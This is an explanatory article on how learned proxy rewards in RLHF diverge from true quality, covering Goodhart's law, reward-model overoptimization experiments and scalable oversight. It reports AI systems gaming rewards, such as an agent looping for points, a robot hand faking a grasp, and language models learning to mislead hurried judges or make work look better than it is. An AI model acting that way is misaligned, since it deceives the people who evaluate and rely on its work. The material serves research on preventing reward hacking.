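# When a learned reward stops tracking success: training AI on answers that people cannot judge

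## What does it mean for a reward to stop tracking success?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its outputs. Each output receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it after first training the model to predict text. After that first stage, the model can continue a document in many ways, some useful and some not, and reinforcement learning makes the continuations that score well more likely.

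For most questions, nobody can compute how good an answer is, so developers train on a substitute score, the *proxy reward*. The *true reward* is how good an answer is by the standard the developers care about, whether or not anyone can measure it. The two often rise together for a while. When they diverge, training keeps optimizing the proxy because it doesn't use the true reward.

### The training loop

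Suppose a person with type 2 diabetes asks a model whether a strict low-carbohydrate diet would lower their chance of a heart attack over the next ten years. Suppose also that the existing trials of the diet lasted a few months, measured weight and blood sugar, and ended far too early to count heart attacks. Training on this question goes as follows:

1. The *policy* (the model in training, regarded as a rule for producing answers) writes several answers. They differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
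2. A person, a program or another model gives each answer a score.
3. In one common version, the algorithm compares each score with the average for the group and slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Answers above the average become a little more probable, answers below it a little less.
4. The cycle repeats with other questions, many thousands of times.

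The score comes without an explanation, so if the high-scoring answers share a confident tone, training strengthens that tone along with whatever else they have in common.

Most set-ups also include a brake. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the usual objective as maximizing

average r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where x is the question, y the answer and r the proxy reward. The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the policy's answers from those it gave at the start, and β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, where the proxy is usually most trustworthy, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

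### Turning preferences into a number

No one can write a formula for a good medical answer, but people can often say which of two answers they prefer, and developers can use those preferences to train a model. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide this method into three steps: collect people's evaluations of outputs, fit a *reward model* that imitates those evaluations, and optimize the policy against the reward model. They trace the idea to revealed preference theory, the part of economics that infers what people want from what they choose.

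When the evaluations are choices between pairs, developers usually fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score that the reward model assigns to answer A, and σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability.

Suppose answer A to the diet question is a confident yes with three citations. Answer B explains that the trials were short, that none of them counted heart attacks, and that anyone taking drugs to lower blood sugar should see a doctor before starting. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5. σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that about 82 reviewers in 100 would pick A. When a reviewer does pick A, the penalty in fitting is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. When a reviewer picks B, the penalty is −ln 0.18, or about 1.70,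 and the fitting procedure pulls the two scores closer. Over many pairs, the scores settle where the predictions best match the choices.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82 percent, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and a comparison produces a winner even when both answers are wrong. The data also record only which answer reviewers picked, so the reward model gets no information about whether they picked A for its tone.

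### Who supplies the score

The common names for these methods reflect where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a reward model that developers fit to people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model replaces the people. This is cheaper, but as Wang and colleagues point out, the training target becomes one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a *verifier* marks the answer as passed or failed, for instance by running a program's tests or comparing a final number with an answer key.

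Real training runs mix these sources. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction-following, and AI models that verify answers to science and mathematics questions. For everything else, a reasoning model compares each response with a fixed reference response, and the developers convert its confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate. Some of the rewards the developers call "verifiable" are therefore an AI model's judgments, though they concern questions that have right answers.

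Writers differ on how far to trust verifiable rewards. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the correctness signals in mathematics and code unambiguous and hard to exploit. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a check a program can run is still a proxy if the check is not the goal. Its own ranking largely reconciles the two views, because it puts exact-match mathematics among the rewards with a small gap between check and goal, and scores for how a model searches the web among those with a large gap. In the diet case, a program could easily confirm that A's three citations exist, but it would be harder to confirm that they support the answer.

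### The truth, a quick opinion and a training score

A third quantity usually lies between the true reward and the proxy, namely what a person would say about the answer in the time available. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) defines all three. The "oracle reward" is what developers want, and establishing it typically takes experts without a time limit. The "human reward" is the judgment of individuals working under a time limit. The training reward is an automatic imitation of the human reward.

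Their programming experiment defined each quantity concretely. A program counted as correct if it passed every test in the dataset for its problem, about 34 on average. University students experienced in Python gave the human verdict, with ten minutes per program. To design the training reward, the researchers first watched how such students work and found that they wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. They then rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset for each problem.

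This proxy correlated with the students' verdicts at 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is nearly as high as the correlation between two students (0.63), and higher than the correlation between the students' verdicts and actual correctness (0.49). A developer who tested the reward only against human verdicts would therefore have found little wrong with it.

The same thing can happen with the diet question. B has the higher true reward because it describes the evidence correctly. A doctor with five minutes reads A, recognizes one of the trials, and approves the answer without opening the other two. With an hour, the doctor would have found that none of the three trials counted heart attacks. The reward model's 82 percent may accurately predict what doctors in a hurry prefer, but training on it makes answers like A more common.

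The reward model can also diverge from the doctors' judgments. If citations mostly accompanied careful work in its training pairs, it may give a high score to an answer with invented citations that any doctor would have caught. More human comparisons can help with that, but they do much less to correct the mistakes hurried doctors make, because the new comparisons come from hurried doctors too.

Wang and colleagues define the "proxy gap" as the true reward minus the proxy reward, and call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true ranking of answers. For preference-based rewards, the ranking definition is safer, because adding a constant to every score changes the gap but does not affect training. In the example, the proxy is misspecified because it ranks A above B, the reverse of the true ranking. *Reward hacking* occurs when training exploits such reversals, so that the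 policy gains proxy reward in ways that do not raise the true reward, or that lower it.

### Three different faults

A policy can do the wrong thing because its designers specified the wrong goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the route, not by advancing around the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared, and averaged 20 percent more points than human players without finishing the race. A reward for citing at least three trials in every medical answer would also specify the wrong goal, even if a program counted the citations accurately.

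In other cases the goal is right but the score measures it badly. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object and people judged its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. Answer A is also such a case if the developers asked reviewers to rate accuracy and the ratings reflected something else. If they had asked only for answers that people like, A would have met the goal, and the goal would be at fault. Which fault occurred therefore depends on what the developers say they wanted, and Krakovna and colleagues call both "specification gaming".

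The remaining fault can occur even when the goal and the score are both right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, it was accompanied by an expert bot that always took the correct route. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong route. The agent still steered skilfully round obstacles, but it followed the new bot even though it could observe the negative reward it was receiving. It had learned to follow its partner, which during training could not be told apart from learning the order.

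They found a similar pattern without reinforcement learning in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten worked examples of evaluating expressions like x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns that the model had to ask about. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

A useful test is to look at the score the bad behaviour receives. Better scoring would have helped with the hovering hand, which scored well, but not with the sphere-visiting agent, which carried on despite scoring badly. More varied training did help in another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, where an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. After training on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, the agent kept collecting shields when the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes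 did not.

Researchers don't distinguish these faults consistently. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and closely related terms for reward hacking, although Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires correct training feedback. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes misspecified goals, also called failures of "outer alignment", from misgeneralized ones, and notes that one system can have both.

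### When people cannot judge the answer

An inaccurate score is hardest to notice on tasks where people cannot tell good answers from bad. Researchers often call these tasks "fuzzy" or "hard to verify", but those labels cover situations that need different remedies. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares splitting tasks into easy and hard with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. A task can also be fuzzy without being hard for people to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, give the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus, where the rule is hard to write down but people get the answer right. They reserve "hard to supervise" for tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

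**Checking takes too much expert time.** Experts can judge the answers, but they don't have time to judge enough of them. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies this case, using a strong AI model to play the expert. Training a weaker model directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 graded answers. A human expert spending ten minutes on each would need more than eight years of full-time work. But an expert can properly grade a sample of a few hundred of the policy's answers, which can show whether quality is still rising with the proxy.

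**The outcome comes late.** *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on why some tasks suit reinforcement learning better than others, gives the example of a new diet. Anyone can propose one in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people takes years. Developers can wait and score the answer against what happens. They can also test the model on old cases if the results are known and were not in its training data. Early measurements such as blood sugar arrive sooner, but they are only proxies for heart attacks, so a reward based on them can also stop tracking success. Bowkis and colleagues point out that waiting is sometimes dangerous in research into whether an AI system is safe to release, because an overly optimistic assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone finds the mistake.

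**Some questions have no agreed correct answer.** Well-informed people will disagree about whether ten years on a strict diet is worth a somewhat lower risk, because that depends on what they value. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how the same answer then earns different rewards from different annotators, and how more careful annotation does not remove this noise. The Bradley–Terry formula hides some of the disagreement, because it gives a prediction of 50 percent both when people are indifferent and when they are split evenly into two firm camps. Developers can still check an answer's factual claims and whether it reports the disagreement fairly. But measurement cannot settle which values the reward should favour, so someone has to decide.

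**The answer is too difficult for the judge to evaluate.** More time does not solve this problem. Casper and colleagues class human carelessness as a tractable problem for RLHF, and people's inability to evaluate difficult work as a fundamental one. They cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people looking for errors in a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical ones, even with no time limit. If the same people audited their own judgments, they would repeat the mistakes they were supposed to find.

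Experts who don't know the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers cases that span several specialties, where no single expert can name the right answer. A kidney specialist may not know the best treatment for a patient with four illnesses, but may know that one of the proposed drugs would be harmful. The method collects these judgments that an option is wrong from different specialists and uses them to estimate how often a model is right, without anyone supplying the correct answer.

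## Why does pushing harder on an imperfect reward make answers worse?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, warned that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when policymakers use it for control. The saying people now call Goodhart's law is broader: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In reinforcement learning, the proxy reward is the measure, and training makes it a target.

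The law doesn't explain why the measure fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the score is true quality plus noise, so selecting high scores also selects luck. The student who comes top in an exam probably knows a lot and probably also guessed well.
- Extremal: the score tracks quality in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Longer medical answers may be better up to one page and worse at ten.
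- Causal: raising the score directly doesn't affect what made it a good sign. Careful writers cite more trials, but adding citations to a careless answer doesn't make it careful.
- Adversarial: someone with other goals exploits the measure. In a story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

These mechanisms respond differently to more pressure. Noise affects every inexact score, but in the simplest case it cannot make answers worse by itself.

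### What noise does

Suppose the proxy score is true quality X plus noise Z. Suppose also that X and Z are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero. Then the average true quality of the answers that score exactly c is

E[X | X + Z = c] = c · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality, the fraction is 0.8. Answers that score 2 have an average quality of 1.6, and answers that score 4 have an average quality of 3.2. The score exaggerates by a growing amount, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

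The same holds for training with the KL penalty from the previous section. The policy that maximizes average score minus β times the KL divergence multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(score/β). Since the score is X + Z, this factor splits into e^(X/β) and e^(Z/β). If the noise is independent of true quality, the first part shifts quality exactly as it would if developers could reward quality directly, and the second only favours answers with high noise. Reducing β strengthens both parts, so some of the movement away from the starting policy doesn't improve quality, but average quality never falls.

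This argument depends on the noise being independent of quality and *light-tailed*, which roughly means that the probability of an error falls at least exponentially as its size grows. If the true reward falls, then one of these assumptions has failed.

### The founding experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a fall systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. This would have required an enormous number of human judgments, so they used a large reward model instead. This *gold reward model* had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on following instructions.

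The gold model scored pairs of answers, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way and reserved a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. Because the gold model could easily score any answer, they could track both the gold and proxy rewards throughout.

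They optimized against the proxy using either ordinary reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* sampling, in which the policy generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's parameters, and a larger n means stronger optimization against the proxy.

With both methods, the gold reward rose at first, then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. This second stage is called *overoptimization*. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge" (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). With 100 candidates, it was a description of a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34).

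### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n they used the formula

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper bound, so the real divergence can be smaller.

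Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward R, measured from the starting policy's average:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly further optimization erodes it.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd. Setting it to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), with a reward of α²/(4β). The whole gain is gone at d = α/β, twice as far from the start. Take α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values:

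| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these values, the first ten candidates bring most of the benefit, and going from 148 to 1,000 loses only 5 percent of it. The benefit would disappear entirely at about 24 million candidates per question. Sampling too many candidates does fairly little harm in best-of-n because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

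For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

The peak reward is β times this distance, and the gain falls to zero at d = e^(α/β), about 2.7 times as far. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats. Reducing β to 0.4 moves it to d = 4.5, or about 20 nats, so a small improvement in the proxy's robustness can allow much more training. But without a penalty, the KL divergence in these experiments grew quickly, roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

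Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes α partly to noise, which makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy. It attributes the eventual fall, and so most of β, to extremal failure, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from, where its scores are less reliable. For example, a reward model might learn from short answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

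### What moves the peak

Harder optimization did less harm when the proxy was larger. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons left it unchanged.

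A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, since it started from better answers. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was similar. This is only weak evidence that stronger policies are safe to optimize, because Gao and colleagues compared just two sizes. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that can.

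At any given distance from the starting policy, runs with the KL penalty had about the same gold reward as runs without it, and a higher proxy reward. The penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. Suppose a run covers its distance in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula becomes

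R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The peak is then k times as far out and k times as high. Gao and colleagues derived the formula but did not test it, and they expect it to fail for large k.

### How far the results carry

The gold standard in this experiment was itself a model that could be wrong. On the sponge question, with 30,000 candidates, the proxy chose an answer about potholes. The gold model scored that answer 0.55, higher than it had scored the sponge, which is the right answer to the riddle. The experiment measures how far the proxy's scores drift from the gold model's, so it cannot detect mistakes that both models make, or cases where the labels differ from what people want, as when hurried doctors approved answer A in the previous section.

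The pattern also appears when answers are checked against known solutions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew.

The curve doesn't always rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this pattern as inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), under other conditions the same analysis allows steady improvement, immediate decline, or decline followed by improvement. The outcome depends on which answers the proxy overrates and whether optimization reaches them.

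### Proxies that are safe at any pressure

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when developers could find a proxy that never leads training astray. They call two reward functions *hackable* if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It leaves out the kitchen, but it never scores a worse set of rooms above a better one.

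This robot has only eight possible policies, since it either cleans each room or doesn't. Language models choose among answers with probabilities, and there the result is much harsher. Suppose three answers have these values:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the answers correctly. A policy that tosses a coin between A and C averages 0.5 on both rewards. Switching to a policy that always gives B raises the proxy reward to 0.6 but lowers the true reward to 0.4.

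Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that can randomize, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives all policies the same value. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't avoid the problem. But for a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, as in the robot's case.

The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee, but it shows little about how often training makes answers worse. In the example, full optimization would settle on A, the best answer under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts any harmful step that exists, however unlikely training is to take it. Their results also assume finite environments.

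### Rare but enormous errors

If no proxy is safe everywhere, developers can try to keep the policy within the range where the proxy works. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty cannot do this reliably when the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error's size grows.

A policy can behave normally almost always but, with probability 10/t, give an answer that the proxy overrates by more than t points. This raises the average proxy reward by roughly 10 points or more, however large t is. The policy's KL divergence from the starting policy depends on how rarely the starting policy gave such answers.

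Suppose the starting policy produces answers whose reward is too high by t with probability 1/t³, a heavy-tailed distribution. The KL divergence from the starting policy is then about 0.15 nats for t = 1,000 and about 0.0003 nats for t = 1,000,000. By producing rarer and more extreme errors, the policy can gain the same proxy reward with almost no divergence. Its true quality barely changes, because nearly all its answers are the same as before. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, a light-tailed distribution, the divergence would stay near 10 nats.

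Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They also show that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines whether optimizing the measure too far is useless for the true goal or harmful to it.

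Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model overrated. Using the best example 1 percent of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They could not search all possible text, so more extreme errors may exist.

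Even if the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiment were light-tailed, the gold reward could have fallen because the errors depended on quality, which is the explanation Kwa and colleagues favour. One of their examples shows how much this dependence matters. True quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but for answers with quality between −1 and 1, it adds an error with a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

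Answers that score above 1 have an average true quality of about 0.74. Those that score above 3 average only about 0.34, because most of them are middling answers that the proxy overrated by chance. Stricter selection makes the result worse, even though the proxy isn't biased for or against any level of quality.

### A correlation that breaks

Developers usually choose a proxy because it agrees with the true reward on the behaviour they have seen. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a *base policy*, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. They say reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

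In one of their simulations, a few autonomous cars try to improve traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy when the cars drive like people, because faster traffic means shorter journeys. But when trained to maximize average speed, the cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

This definition covers fewer cases than overoptimization does. In the best-of-n table above, answers start getting worse after 148 candidates but stay better than the starting policy's until about 24 million. Laidlaw and colleagues would call it reward hacking only beyond 24 million.

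Their main theorem bounds the damage. If r is the correlation under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

with both gains in standard deviations of the base policy's rewards. The χ² ("chi-squared") divergence is another measure of how far the policy has moved. To calculate it, take how many times likelier each answer has become, average this over the new policy's answers, and subtract 1.

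Suppose the correlation r is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward might still have risen, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

A χ² penalty discourages unusual answers much more strongly than a KL penalty does. KL divergence uses the logarithm of how much likelier an answer has become, while χ² divergence uses the full ratio. Going from best-of-148 to best-of-1,000 raises the KL formula from 4.0 to 5.9 nats, but raises χ² from about 73 to about 500. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalizing χ² instead of KL.

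They tested this on language models with a large reward model as the true reward and a small one as the proxy. The table shows the median true reward over five runs:

| Training | True reward |
| --- | --- |
| Base policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Either penalty prevented the collapse. χ² beat KL by only 0.13 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs. The benefit of both penalties doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues' finding about the KL penalty, because the unpenalized runs here had gone far past their peak, and stopping them early might have worked just as well. Laidlaw and colleagues also reported each method at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which developers normally can't measure.

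Their other recommendation, to penalize changes in the situations a policy ends up in rather than changes in its individual actions, mattered more. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Slightly lower doses looked harmless individually but eventually pushed patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalizing changes in the patients' condition improved on the base policy by about a third, while penalizing changes in actions did not improve on it. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they can differ for AI agents that take many steps.

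### How much pressure the data can support

The information a proxy carries about the true reward limits how far it can guide optimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves an extreme version of this for a stylized model. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it does worse than one that ignores it. If the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy with a modest amount of information is still useful.

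For ordinary training, the practical question is how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of human comparisons. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

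√min(ln M, K)

If answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of N answers is about σ√(2 ln N) better than average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. So even perfect use of the data amounts to picking the best of at most 2M answers, or fewer if only some of them suit the question.

Because of the logarithm, adding data has little effect. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40 percent, and doubling it from its value at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. By the same rule, ten times as much data supports about 2.3 more nats of optimization, which in best-of-n means about ten times as many candidates.

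Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each reached. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. Plain ln M explained 99.0 percent, so the experiment is stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the square root. The pattern held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

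The rule describes the best achievable result, in which gains level off when the data run out but quality doesn't fall. In the theoretical construction, the proxy scores each answer at its expected quality given the data, so answers the data provide no information about get an average score and optimization doesn't favor them. Real reward models can give such answers high scores. Optimization then favors them, and true quality falls. Overconfident scores are therefore a separate problem from limited data, and developers can reduce them without collecting more comparisons, for example by making the reward model score unfamiliar answers more conservatively.

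This experiment also has limits. The gold standard was again a model, and the researchers used best-of-n and a related reweighting method instead of training a policy. They added data by adding questions, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two questions and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the benefit may come from the variety of questions rather than the number of comparisons. The researchers used the gold reward to find each peak, but a developer who sees only the proxy needs some trustworthy judgments of the policy's current answers to know when to stop.

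## What changes when the model knows more than its judge?

Trustworthy judgments of a policy's answers become harder to get as the policy becomes more capable than its judge. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, describes the problem as a graph in which the difficulty of tasks AI can attempt rises as AI improves, while the difficulty of tasks people can reliably evaluate stays flat. Leike, who then worked on RLHF at OpenAI, expected RLHF to start failing where the two lines cross.

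Past that point, some wrong answers go undetected. The more serious claim is that training makes such answers more common, and it rests on five premises:

1. The judge accepts some wrong answers.
2. The errors are systematic, meaning that the judge accepts some kinds of wrong answer much more often than others.
3. The policy can find those kinds of answer.
4. Giving them earns more reward than anything else the policy could do.
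5. The judge doesn't notice, so nobody corrects the reward.

### Approval can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions before training and 1,000 similar ones afterwards, and a judge accepts or rejects each answer. The numbers are invented:

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers | 600 | 500 |
| Right answers accepted | 570 (95%) | 475 (95%) |
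| Wrong answers accepted | 80 of 400 (20%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Approval | 65% | 82.5% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 88% | 58% |

Let a be the share of answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

approval = a·t + (1 − a)·f

If f had stayed at 20 percent, the fall in accuracy would have cut approval to 57.5 percent. The rise in f to 70 percent adds 25 points to that.

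Knowing that the judge makes mistakes doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the developer measured t and f before training and uses them to correct the later approval figure. Solving 0.95a + 0.20(1 − a) = 0.825 gives a = 0.83, so accuracy appears to have risen from 60 to 83 percent, but it has actually fallen to 50 percent. The correction fails because training changed f. The developer could detect this from the approval figure only if it rose above 95 percent, the highest value possible at the old error rates.

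### Where the premises fail

Some judges make no relevant mistakes. A program that checks formal proofs accepts only valid ones, barring bugs, and the rules of chess settle who won. The argument doesn't apply in such cases, however much the policy knows, but it does apply to medical advice, research plans and large programs, because even experts approve some bad ones.

If the judge's mistakes were random, training would still favour right answers, which in the example would be 75 percentage points more likely to pass than wrong ones. But judges' mistakes usually have a pattern. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier research showing that AI judges favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and their own answers. A reward model can also turn random mistakes into systematic ones. If a tired reviewer mislabels one answer, a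 reward model trained on that label may repeat the mistake on similar answers.

Whether the policy finds these answers depends partly on luck, because training can only reinforce what the policy happens to produce. The policy can produce them without representing them as wrong or aiming to fool anyone. Evidence is mixed for the expectation that a more capable policy produces convincing wrong answers more often. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the larger of two policies showed about the same gap between proxy and gold reward as the smaller, but Elasky and colleagues cite a finding that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize.

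A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes something similar from working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. According to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), AI models seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it, especially where the work is hard to check. This is one person's impression from unusually demanding tasks.

A policy that can fool the judge gains nothing by doing so on questions it can easily answer correctly. Suppose the judge accepts a certain style of wrong answer 70 percent of the time, and a plain attempt at the question is right with probability q. At the judge's original error rates, the plain attempt passes with probability 0.95q + 0.20(1 − q), which exceeds 0.70 only if q is above two thirds. The same judge can therefore be harmless on questions the policy usually gets right but reward persuasion on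 questions it usually gets wrong. A more capable policy gets more of the old questions right, which helps, but developers then tend to train it on harder ones.

The last premise depends on how soon mistakes show. A faulty program often fails when somebody runs it. The harm from bad advice about diet and heart attacks may take ten years to show, and even then nobody may connect a heart attack with the advice. The argument is therefore strongest for hard questions where the reward is an opinion and the consequences come late, and weak for formal mathematics and any easy task.

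### When the judge sees only part of what happened

A policy can have information its judge lacks because it observes more of the run. For example, an AI agent may run hundreds of commands while its user reads a short log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF does in this situation. They assume a careful evaluator who uses the log of each run to form a belief about what happened, works out the run's expected value under that belief, and tends to prefer the run with the higher value. Standard RLHF then selects the policy whose runs look best to the evaluator.

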